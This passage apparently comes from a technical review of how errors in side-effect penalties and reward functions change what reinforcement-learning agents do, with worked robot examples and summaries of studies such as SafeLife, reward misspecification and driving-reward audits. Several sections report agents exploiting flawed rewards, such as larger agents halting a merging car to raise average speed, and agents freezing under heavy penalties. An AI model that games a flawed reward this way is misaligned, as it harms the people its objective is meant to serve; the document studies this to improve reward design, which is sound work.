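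Under these estimates, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever one or none is left. It remains best if the true ordering cost is anywhere from 46% below the estimate to 4% above it. It also remains best if the true penalty for a waiting customer is up to 3% below the estimate or any amount above it. If both estimates may be wrong at once, in any direction, the policy is certain to remain best only for errors of up to 2%.

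The tolerance is only 2% because the best policy and its alternative are almost equally good. At the threshold, the shop stops reordering when it has one item left. According to Tan and Hartman's figures, skipping that order once would cost the shop 85 cents, compared with a total expected profit of $858.50.

A hospital model is similarly sensitive to a reward parameter. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) studies rules for moving patients to intensive care early, each defined by a threshold. The researchers looked for the rule that does best under the worst plausible assumptions about how patients' conditions change. The best rule was number 8 when the parameter was 240 and number 4 when it was 260. Each rule's performance stayed stable in hospital simulations, so the parameter mainly affected which rule the model recommended.

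### Scale errors, ratio errors, omissions and noise

A scale error multiplies every penalty by the same factor. This could happen if the owner answers in minutes but the robot reads her answers as steps. Like a wrong penalty weight β, a scale error can make the robot too hasty or too cautious, but it can't reverse a choice between two routes of equal length.

Errors in the ratio between side effects can reverse such a choice. On the three routes, it also takes a smaller error of this kind to change which route is best. Suppose the owner understates the severe penalty and overstates the mild one by the same percentage. Route A becomes best once the error exceeds one fifteenth, or about 7%, whereas an error common to both penalties has to reach 20% to have this effect. A robot that records only objections scores both stains as 10, which is also a ratio error and also makes A the best route.

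An omitted side effect has a penalty of zero. This is harmless if the robot would choose the same route with the correct penalty. For example, leaving out the mild stain makes route B look better, and B is already the right choice. But omitting the severe stain causes the robot to choose route A instead.

Correct penalties for some effects can make things worse when another effect has no penalty. Suppose a baby sleeps beside route B, and waking it is as bad as 4 steps. Counting every side effect, the routes are now as bad as 20 steps for A, 23 for B and 22 for C. A robot with no penalties takes A, which happens to be best. A robot with the correct penalties for both stains, but none for waking the baby, takes B, the worst route. Adjusting β can't add a penalty for waking the baby, because β only multiplies the existing penalty, which is zero.

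Random noise differs from answer to answer. Suppose the owner's answers are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10%. Route A then looks better than B about 19% of the time. If the same 10% error affected both answers equally, A would look better only about 2% of the time. Asking four times and averaging the answers reduces the 19% figure to about 4%. Repetition doesn't help with a scale error or an omission, which every answer shares.

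Noise also becomes more harmful as the number of options grows, because an optimiser favours options whose costs it has underestimated. For example, a clean route might cost exactly 19, while a route with a stain truly costs 20 but has an estimated cost with a random error of standard deviation 1. The robot wrongly chooses the route with the stain 16% of the time. With ten such routes and independent errors, at least one has an estimated cost below 19 about 82% of the time, and the robot then takes a route with a stain.

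Tan and Hartman also let the errors vary between states and over time. They prove that the tolerance for such errors is never larger than for constant errors, and is smaller under some conditions.

### Penalties that are too low and too high

If the penalties are too low, the robot causes damage that the owner would have accepted a longer route to avoid. If they are too high, it takes detours she considers a waste of time. For the three routes, setting the penalties too high is worse for her than setting them too low, but this depends on the distances in the room.

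Suppose a detour of D steps avoids one side effect with a true penalty of p. A robot that wrongly refuses the detour loses p − D, which can't exceed p, while one that wrongly takes it loses D − p, which has no upper limit. If the true penalty is 10 and the owner says 1,000 to be safe, the robot will accept a detour of 900 steps, for a net loss of 890. This assumes that p includes everything that makes the damage bad, such as the fact that a ruined heirloom is gone for good. An owner who overstates a penalty will see the robot taking long detours and can lower the number, but one who understates it may not find out until the heirloom is broken.

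With discounting, excessive penalties can stop the robot from delivering the box at all. If each step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.95, standing still for ever gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. Suppose furniture blocks route C and the stain on either remaining route occurs at the first step. The 14 steps of route B contribute about −10.2, and a mild penalty of 5 brings the return to about −15.2, so the robot delivers the box. If the owner doubles both penalties, the return for B falls to about −20.2 and the return for A is even lower, so the robot's best policy is to leave the box where it is. Without discounting, waiting for ever would have a lower return than any delivery, so the robot would always deliver eventually. A designer can also prevent the standstill by adding a large enough reward for finishing the task.

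If nobody knows whether the penalties are too high or too low, the robot can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, called the minimax regret policy. Suppose the true penalties are somewhere between half and double the stated 10 and 5. If they are double, the totals for routes A, B and C are 30, 24 and 22 (lower is better), so A has a regret of 8. If they are half, the totals are 15, 16.5 and 22, so C has a regret of 7. Route B's regret never exceeds 2, so B is the minimax regret choice.

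This policy is hard to find in larger problems. Oh and Kim's algorithm first lists every policy that is best for some possible reward function, by moving from each region to its neighbours. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of this list, which can be very long.

### A limit on the loss

Whatever the task, there is a limit to how much reward the owner can lose because of an error in the penalty. Let R be the owner's true reward, including penalties, and R̂ the reward the robot maximises. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every action in every state.

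First, consider one fixed policy. Its behaviour is the same under both rewards, so its expected reward at each step differs by at most e. With discount factor γ, the difference in total value is at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states this as part of the simulation lemma, a standard result that also allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

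Now let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the policy that is best under R̂. Write V for true value and V̂ for value under R̂. Three inequalities hold:

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + e / (1 − γ)

V̂(π*) ≤ V̂(π̂)

V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π̂) + e / (1 − γ)

The first and third apply the result for a fixed policy, and the second holds because π̂ is best under R̂. Chaining them together gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

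The left-hand side is the regret. With e = 1 and γ = 0.95, the regret is at most 2/0.05 = 40. *Model approximation* (2024) proves a more general version, which again allows for errors in the transition probabilities, and credits it to Müller (1997). For a task without discounting that lasts at most H steps, the same argument gives a bound of 2eH.

### Why the real loss is usually smaller

A limit of 40 isn't very informative for the box-pushing robot. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95, even standing still forever would lose it only 20 units of discounted reward.

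The limit can't be lowered without knowing more about the errors. For example, a robot might have to choose one of two rooms to patrol forever. One room truly earns 1 per step and the other −1, but the robot's reward function gives 0 for both, so each value is off by exactly 1. If the robot picks the worse room, it loses 2 per step, which adds up to the full 40.

Few errors are this unfortunate. Oh and Kim use a quantity called the occupancy frequency, f(s, a), which is the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s. A policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) · f(s, a) over all states and actions. Writing f* for the truly best policy and f̂ for the robot's policy, a short calculation gives a tighter limit:

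regret ≤ Σ (R − R̂) · (f* − f̂).

The bound holds because the robot's policy is at least as good as π* under R̂, so subtracting the difference between them under R̂ cannot decrease the right-hand side. Errors in R̂ therefore count only where the two policies behave differently. If both policies scratch the same floorboard equally often, even a large error in the penalty for scratching it adds nothing to the regret.

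Suppose the owner gives the severe stain an 8.5 instead of a 10, and the robot takes route A. The error is 1.5, and it affects one push on one route. The tighter limit on regret is therefore 1.5, and the actual regret is 1. The general limit for runs of up to 22 steps is 2 × 1.5 × 22 = 66.

The tighter limit requires knowing the truly best policy, so it is more useful for explaining an error than for predicting the loss it will cause.

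### Small regret can hide severe damage

When the robot takes route A instead of B, the regret is 1, or about 5% of the cost of the best route, but the owner gets a severe stain instead of a mild one. The regret is small because the 4 steps the robot saves almost make up for the extra damage.

The owner should hardly mind this trade if she trusts her penalties, but she has good reason to mind if she was unsure about the penalty of 10. The trade is also harder to accept when one person saves the time and another suffers the damage, as when a self-driving car drives quickly through a puddle and splashes a pedestrian.

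Regret can also be small because the damage is rare, or because it happens late and discounting shrinks the penalty. For example, a 1% chance of damage penalized as heavily as 100 steps lowers the expected return by only as much as one extra step. Tests of a robot should therefore count severe side effects separately instead of relying on low regret.

### Low average error and high regret

The proof above assumes a limit on the largest error anywhere. Researchers who train a reward function on human feedback usually measure its average error on a sample, and a low average provides much less protection.

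Suppose a robot has learned the correct penalty for 99 of 100 state-action pairs, but for the remaining pair, a push over the rug, it has learned 0 instead of 10. The average error is only 0.1, but if that push lies on the shortest route, the robot will make it on every run. Adding another 900 pairs with correct penalties in far corners of the house would lower the average error to 0.01 without changing the route.

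*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that learn from human feedback. Training changes the answers a model gives, so the reward function has to score answers unlike those on which the developers tested it. Good predictions on the original answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. One remedy is to average several reward models, which makes the result less sensitive to errors peculiar to any one model. This presumably helps with random noise but not with a side effect that all the models omit.

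*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes another approach, defining misalignment as the average error over the states and actions that a policy visits. In the rug example, this measure would reveal the missing penalty.

But it would miss the opposite mistake. A robot that doubles both stain penalties takes route C, which has no stains, so the robot never applies an incorrect penalty. Its measured misalignment is zero, but its regret is 3. To detect overcaution, researchers also have to check the penalties on routes the robot avoids.

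Searching harder for a high score can increase the harm from a given error. A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate n of them and keep the one that a learned reward function scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares this procedure's apparent success with its true regret. The chosen answer has an n/(n + 1) chance of scoring at least as well as a fresh one under the learned reward, but the true regret can grow at least in proportion to the reward function's error times the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 25 answers to 100 raises the apparent success rate from 96% to 99% but doubles this lower limit on the regret. As with the ten stained routes, having more options makes it more likely that the winner was chosen because of an error.

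An error can help, even when it affects options the agent uses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, which gradually make an agent more likely to choose options that score above its current average. They prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre option that the agent already chooses often. Wrongly giving this option a low reward can therefore speed up learning.

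In the example with three routes, suppose the true penalties were 20 and 10, so that C was best, but the robot mostly took B at first. Overstating the penalty for the mild stain could help it discover C sooner. This is consistent with the thresholds, which determine the best policy under a given reward, not how long an agent takes to find it.

Shang and colleagues also prove that a wrong reward for an option the agent rarely tries at first has little effect. But for this guarantee to hold over longer training, the initial probability of trying the option has to be exponentially smaller. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a robot that computes its best policy directly, like the box-pushing robot of Saisubramanian and colleagues. Such a robot will find a shortcut over the rug without a penalty even if it has never tried it.

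The theory covers only problems with a single decision and a simple form of policy. In experiments with full language models, Shang and colleagues tested accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted a model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

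## Experiments with badly chosen penalties

The thresholds in the previous section assume that a robot finds the best policy for its penalties. Agents that learn by trial and error often learn a worse policy, so a wrong penalty can affect them differently. Experiments and audits also give some idea of how wrong the penalties people choose are in practice.

### Changing the penalty weight in SafeLife

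SafeLife is a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks through the grid and earns reward for a task, such as creating living cells in marked places. The side effect is damage to green patterns that are unrelated to the task but stand in the agent's way. Some of these patterns are so fragile that the agent can disturb them just by walking past.

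Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a company that sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, compares SafeLife agents trained with different penalty weights. The article scores every agent with the same formula, whatever its weight in training:

score = 75 · (reward) + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · (side effects)

The middle term favours agents that finish early. An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nothing and damages nothing, so it scores 0.

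In the pattern-creation task, every agent scored below 0, partly because the formula counts damage heavily. Assuming that reward and side effects both run from 0 to 1, an agent that earns half the reward and uses all 1,000 steps has 37.5 points, and it loses them all once its side effects exceed 0.19. Damage is also hard to avoid in this task because there are so many green patterns. Agents could get a moderately high reward or cause little damage, but not both. The article suggests that a safe agent may have to leave the task half finished.

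An agent that maximised the score would never fall below 0, because it could always stand still and score 0. The agents that scored below 0 either trained on an objective that traded damage for reward at a different rate from the score formula, or failed to find a good policy for their objective.

Removing patterns was easier, and most agents did well. Small penalty weights all gave similar results. Once the weight reached about 0.35, the agents' task performance dropped quickly, and soon afterwards their side effects fell to almost zero because they had given up on the task. Weights & Biases found no good compromise, since performance got worse before safety got better.

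The thresholds predict an abrupt change, but not an interval in which task reward and damage both get worse. If an agent always finds the best policy, a higher weight can't reduce its task reward without also reducing the penalized damage. A policy with less reward and no less damage would score lower than the old one at any weight. The bad interval must therefore come from imperfect training, or from a difference between the training objective and the final test's measures.

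In a navigation task, the agent only had to reach an exit. It could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones, which were soon replaced by new random patterns anyway. Higher weights tended to reduce the damage, but it stayed substantial at every weight, and no agent reliably learned to prefer the yellow side. Changing the discount factor made much less difference than changing the weight.

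The experimenters varied the weight deliberately, and no one stated how bad a broken pattern was. The results therefore don't show whether people can give accurate penalties, but they do show that an accurate penalty may not be enough. Even if an owner had stated the perfect weight for the navigation task, this training method would still have produced an agent that trampled the green patterns.

### Raising the weight during training

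Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got better results in SafeLife, including on the same pattern-creation task. Their impact measure penalized the agent for changing how well it could pursue a randomly generated goal. They raised the penalty weight steadily during training, by default from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty for damage is small at first, so the agent can learn the task and then learn to do it more carefully. If the weight is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

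In one of the easier tasks, they tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at 1 and 5.

The table compares their agents at the default setting with agents that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
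| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Creating patterns, with random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The designers of SafeLife had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of the best possible policies but need not be of learned ones. They suspect that their penalty happened to also guide the agent towards the task.

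It is unclear how much the gradual increase in the penalty's weight contributed, because Turner and colleagues changed both the kind of penalty and its schedule, and did not compare their schedule with a constant weight. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

If the schedule does help, the owner's penalty should be the final weight in training, and the smaller weights before it serve only to help the robot learn. A robot may freeze when the full penalty is first applied even if the owner didn't set it too high.

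### Wrong relative weights and more capable agents

The SafeLife experiments varied the weight of the whole penalty. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also tested errors in the relative weights of several effects. They used four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each simulation, they defined a true reward and trained agents on one or more deliberately wrong versions of it, nine in total. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how much the errors reduced it.

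Four of the nine wrong rewards contained the right elements but gave one of them too little weight.

| Simulation | What had too little weight | Did more capable agents earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| COVID-19 | Harm to health | No |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth movement | No |

Only one error in four did harm in this comparison, which fits the earlier finding that the best policy often stays the same over a range of penalties. The result for *Riverraid* is less reassuring than it looks, because when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that reward for longer in a separate test, the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell.

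The other five rewards measured the wrong thing, measured the right thing in only some places, or left something out. Four of them lowered the true reward. One reward in the COVID-19 simulation had no penalty for political cost. The larger agents kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but they imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, when the public would be least willing to accept them.

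Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network that controlled the agent, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the wrong reward measured average speed instead of average travel time. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp permanently so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised both average speed and average travel time, because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

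The behaviour changed suddenly, as it does at the thresholds in the previous section, but here the reward stayed the same and only the agent changed. The error was harmless until an agent was capable enough to exploit it. A household penalty could fail in the same way. If the owner's old robot never discovers the shortcut over the rug, she cannot tell that her penalty is too low until she buys a more capable robot that does.

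Comparing the wrong reward with the true one on ordinary behaviour would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of an agent, and in most cases it was strongly positive even where the larger agents did badly. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one, but each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

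In the diabetes simulation, whether a medical improvement counted as a loss depended on how risk was converted into money. The wrong reward counted only the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford treatment. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, an extra unit saves money only if it lowers the chance of a visit by more than about 1 in 4,200. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost was higher.

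All of these errors were artificial, so "one in four" is not an estimate of how often a person's misjudged weight would do harm. The misweighted rewards also all gave something too little weight, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an owner sets a huge penalty to be on the safe side.

### The price of a crash in driving research

Researchers who train self-driving cars in simulation have to choose a penalty for collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined the reward functions of ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space.

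In seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven, published with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress, with small adjustments for speed and for leaving the lane. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets about 501 points, and a parked car gets 0. As Knox and colleagues describe the units, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving 0.02 millimetres.

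In the other two, staying parked was better than a certain crash, so we can calculate how many successful trips make up for one crash. One of them, a reward function for crossing an intersection, gives the car 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second.

| Trip | Time | Collision | Arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 4 seconds | −0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0.8 |
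| Crash after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Parked for 20 seconds | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Compared with staying parked, a successful crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1. So 9.1/1.8, or about five, successful crossings make up for one crash. Knox and colleagues express the same thing as a probability p of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.835.

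A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 110 metres, counting the half crossing before the crash. Any car that crashes less often earns more by driving than by staying still.

The strictest of the nine reward functions, from a study of driving through crowds, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. (The appendix gives the crash a total of −515.71, which seems to be an error, because the formula gives about −2,342 and only this value leads to the published result.) According to Knox and colleagues, this break-even rate is still about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for legally drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. For the intersection reward function to break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to roughly 180,000, if they changed nothing else.

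These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues also ignore discounting, although most of the studies used it in training. One of the nine studies used a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gap between these estimates and human drivers is so large that more careful assumptions would hardly close it.

It seems unlikely that any of these researchers thought five crossings were worth a crash. Researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the weights or other parts of the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. They chose the penalties at least partly to help the agent learn. The audit is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge how bad a crash is, and much better evidence that they don't work out what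 their numbers imply.

An owner who types in a penalty of 10 for a stain could make the same mistake, and the same arithmetic would help her notice it. Suppose that leaving the box where it is counts as a loss of 30 steps, and a clean delivery takes 10. Each clean delivery then gains 20. If the penalty for ruining an heirloom is 200, a delivery that ruins one is 10 + 200 − 30 = 180 worse than leaving the box. Nine clean deliveries make up for that, so the robot will keep delivering even if it ruins about one heirloom for every nine clean deliveries. She may find it easier to reject that rate than to judge whether 200 is the right number.

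One defence of low collision penalties is that an agent that drives badly at first would otherwise learn not to drive at all, much as the SafeLife agents stopped moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Turner and colleagues used a similar schedule, but their final weight was a setting for the algorithm and did not come from anyone's view of the harm.

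Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every effect of driving in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. Governments already do this for some of the most serious effects. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Other effects, such as a frightened passenger, have no official price. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still criticized self-driving research for giving too little attention to reward design.

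### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed people choosing the numbers in a reward function. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom reported designing their most recent reward function by trial and error.

The main study had 30 participants with experience or training in the field, more than half of them PhD students. They had an hour to work on a small game in which an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.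 They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

An easy correct answer is to give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this, but 97% of participants added something, such as points for not being thirsty.

Fifty-three percent of participants submitted rewards that failed in at least one layout of the game, meaning that the best policy under those rewards was not the best policy for the task. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Similarly, penalties that lead to the right route in one room can lead to the wrong one in a room with different distances.

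The most common cause was rating how good each situation is on its own, which 83% of participants did. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers seem reasonable as a description of how pleasant the states are, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, or about 60 points in a full game before discounting. Walking to the food risks −1 per step if the agent becomes thirsty on the way, so its best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

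Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. The others made the same mistake as the owner who gives each of five pushes over her rug a penalty of 10 when she means 10 for the whole mess. This is discouraging because the participants were trained and know how the agent uses the numbers, while most owners don't.

Adjusting the numbers while watching the agent also led people to discard rewards that would have worked better with some learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues retested participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. With DDQN, for example, one participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training, compared with about 1,000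 for the reward they submitted.

A larger experiment without participants gave a similar result. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward that worked well with one discount factor was hardly more likely than any other to work well with the other. Their measure covers all of training, so it partly reflects how fast an agent learns as well as which policy it ends up with.

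An owner who keeps adjusting a penalty until her robot behaves would have this problem too. The final penalty suits one robot, with one set of settings, in one room, and may be a poor measure of how bad she thinks the stain is.

These errors came from numbers that people chose themselves, so the study is more relevant to elicited penalties than the experiments with SafeLife and the traffic simulation, where the errors were deliberate. However, the participants had a harder job than an owner would, because they had to design a complete reward, while an owner only has to set a penalty for damage. The participants also had a clear goal, so the researchers could check their answers against it. Booth and colleagues tested only one game.

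### Numbers from people without training

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) asked whether people without expertise in AI could do something similar. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. After each video, they filled in a table of scores meant to make an agent behave the same way. The researchers then computed the best policy for those scores and checked whether it matched the video.

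About 47% of the 45 answers were correct. In two follow-up versions with 5 and 15 participants, 67% were. Participants also tried to produce the same behaviour by listing the facts that should be true at the end, such as where the suitcase should be. Rani and colleagues expected this to be easier, but at first only 18% of the lists were correct, and in the follow-ups the two methods were about equally accurate. But scoring took longer, at about 149 seconds per table compared with 82 seconds per list, and most participants said that lists were easier.

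This is better than the experts' results might have suggested, but the test was more lenient. A table of scores counted as correct if it produced one particular behaviour in one setting, while the experts' rewards had to work in every layout. Participants also didn't have to weigh damage against time. Many different tables would have passed, yet about 53% of the answers failed in the main study and a third failed in the follow-ups. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and point out that the tasks were small and involved no randomness.

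Other recent work is on catching bad numbers after someone has chosen them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between different ways of behaving, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also deals with reward tuning. Comparing a car that crashes with one that stays parked is a simple check of this kind. According to the 2025 paper, its measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones. An owner who had set penalties of 10 and 5 could check them by looking at the three routes and deciding whether she would really accept the mild stain on route B to avoid the 8 extra steps of route C.

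## Approvals, corrections and severity labels in place of numbers

A person who can't say how many extra steps a robot should take to keep a rug clean can usually still tell it that it did something wrong, or show it a better way. Several methods ask only for this kind of feedback and convert it into penalties with a fixed rule, which determines their size.

### How each answer becomes a penalty

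In the experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, an action gets a penalty of 0 if the person accepts it and a fixed penalty k if the person rejects it. They set k to 10, the largest penalty in the problem. Anand and Saisubramanian add rankings and severity labels. Their full study, with three more co-authors, appeared in February 2026. The table shows how each format converts to penalties.

| Format | What the person does | What gets a penalty of 0 | What gets a penalty of 10 |
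|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Approved actions | Rejected actions |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with a severe side effect | Approved actions, even if they do mild damage | Rejected actions |
| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | The named action, and any action the person let pass | Every other action in the state where the robot stopped |
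| Demonstration mismatch | Does the task while the robot compares its own plan | Planned actions that match | Planned actions that differ |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen action | The other action |
| Severity label | Also says whether a rejected action does mild or severe damage | Accepted actions | Severe damage (mild damage gets 5) |

Some of these rules produce wrong penalties even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose a car reaches a puddle and can move slowly or fast in any of four directions. Only the four fast moves splash anyone. If the passenger stops the car and names one slow move, the car records a penalty of 10 for the other seven moves, including the three remaining slow ones, which are harmless.

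Demonstrations have a similar flaw. If the owner walks around the left side of a table out of habit when the robot had planned to go right, the robot infers that going right does damage. It also learns nothing about places the owner didn't visit.

Rankings of random pairs are worse. When both actions are harmless, the person still has to pick one, and the other gets the maximum penalty of 10. In a state with four possible actions, one of them harmful, three of the six possible pairs contain only harmless actions, so half of the questions would result in the maximum penalty for a harmless action.

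Nobody can judge every action in every state, so the robot has to generalise. Saisubramanian and colleagues train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the missing penalties, and the robot then plans again using the predictions. In the box-pushing task, the model's only inputs are whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on. One complaint about a square of rug, even a mistaken one, therefore counts against every square of rug in the house.

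### The three routes with a single penalty

On the three routes across a room, the owner's true penalties of 10 and 5 make route B the best. If she strictly disapproves of every stain, the robot records a penalty of 10 for both. The totals are then 20 for A, 24 for B and 22 for C, so the robot takes route A.

Changing the fixed penalty doesn't help. Above a penalty of 12, the robot takes route C, which the owner likes least. The robot never takes route B, because it has the same penalty as A and is 4 steps longer. If furniture blocks route C, the robot takes A no matter how large the single penalty is.

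The next table compares the formats, assuming that the robot first plans to take route A, that the owner judges only damage, not time, and that choosing a route is a single action at the door.

| Format | Penalties recorded for A, B and C | Route taken | Route taken if C is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | 10, 10, 0 | A | A |
| Lenient approval | 10, 0, 0 | B | B |
| Correction | 10, 10, 0 | A | B |
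| Demonstration mismatch | 10, none, 0 | B | B |
| Severity label | 10, 5, 0 | B | B |

The owner shows the robot route C, so the robot learns that A is bad but learns nothing about B, which it assumes is harmless. It therefore records 0 for B, and the totals become 20 and 14. The demonstration leads to the right route only by luck. Correction works better when C is blocked, because the owner then has to say which of two harmful actions is less harmful.

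Lenient approval is right here because the mild stain happens to be worth accepting. If route C took 16 steps instead of 22, it would be the best route, but the robot would calculate a total of only 14 for B and choose B, with a regret of 3.

### Tests with simulated answers

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared the formats on two kinds of 15-by-15 grid, with five layouts of each. One was the box-pushing task, and in the other a car drove past puddles to a destination. A fast move cost 1 and a slow one 2, and driving fast through a puddle had a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not. The robots could ask up to 7,000 questions, which a program answered using the penalties written into the simulation.

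The robots looked for the plan with the lowest total penalty within an allowed loss of task performance, called slack, instead of adding the penalty to the task cost.

In layouts with avoidable side effects, corrections reduced the damage with the fewest answers. Strict approval and exact penalties both reduced it significantly after 500 answers. Lenient approval did less well because the robot never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always minimise the damage, even when the robot received more of them.

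The size of the penalty hardly mattered in these layouts, so the result is weaker support for strict approval than it appears. The researchers had allowed just enough loss of task performance for the robot to avoid all damage. A robot that minimises its total penalty will then do no damage as long as every harmful action has some positive penalty, whether that is 1 or 1,000. The avoidable cases therefore test whether a format finds the damage, but provide little evidence about whether it measures the damage correctly.

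The researchers also built box-pushing layouts in which every path to the goal caused side effects. Strict approval did worse in these layouts, for the same reason as on the three routes. When all damage has the same penalty, the robot minimises the number of harmful actions, regardless of their severity. Suppose one path needs two severe pushes with a true penalty of 10 each, and another needs three mild pushes with a true penalty of 5 each. The true totals are 20 and 15, so the mild path is better. If every push is given a penalty of 10, the totals become 20 and 30, and the robot chooses the severe path.

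Demonstrations performed as well as the other feedback formats when damage was unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues do not explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with the poor performance of demonstrations elsewhere.

The finding about unavoidable damage comes only from the box-pushing experiments. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), an earlier report of the same experiments, mentions similar results for driving. The 2022 paper leaves driving out of this comparison because the car can always avoid a splash by slowing down. Both papers describe the driving task in the same way, so the later statement seems correct.

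The formats also cover different states. Random questions spread over the whole grid, while corrections and demonstrations come only from states along a route. Narrow coverage is not always a problem. The researchers also let robots explore a simulator that reported the penalty of each action, and robots that took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time did about equally well. Most of them probably saw only the region around their usual route, but that is where a robot most needs to know about damage. Learning from the simulator requires no human answers, though a designer has to put the penalties into it.

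Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a version of the combined objective by adapting an earlier method and giving it penalties learned from exact answers. It did poorly regardless of the number of answers. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, sometimes almost as well as a robot that knew everything from the start. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they had to modify the method to use it at all, but it suggests that a robot that adds penalties to task costs is more sensitive to errors in what it has learned.

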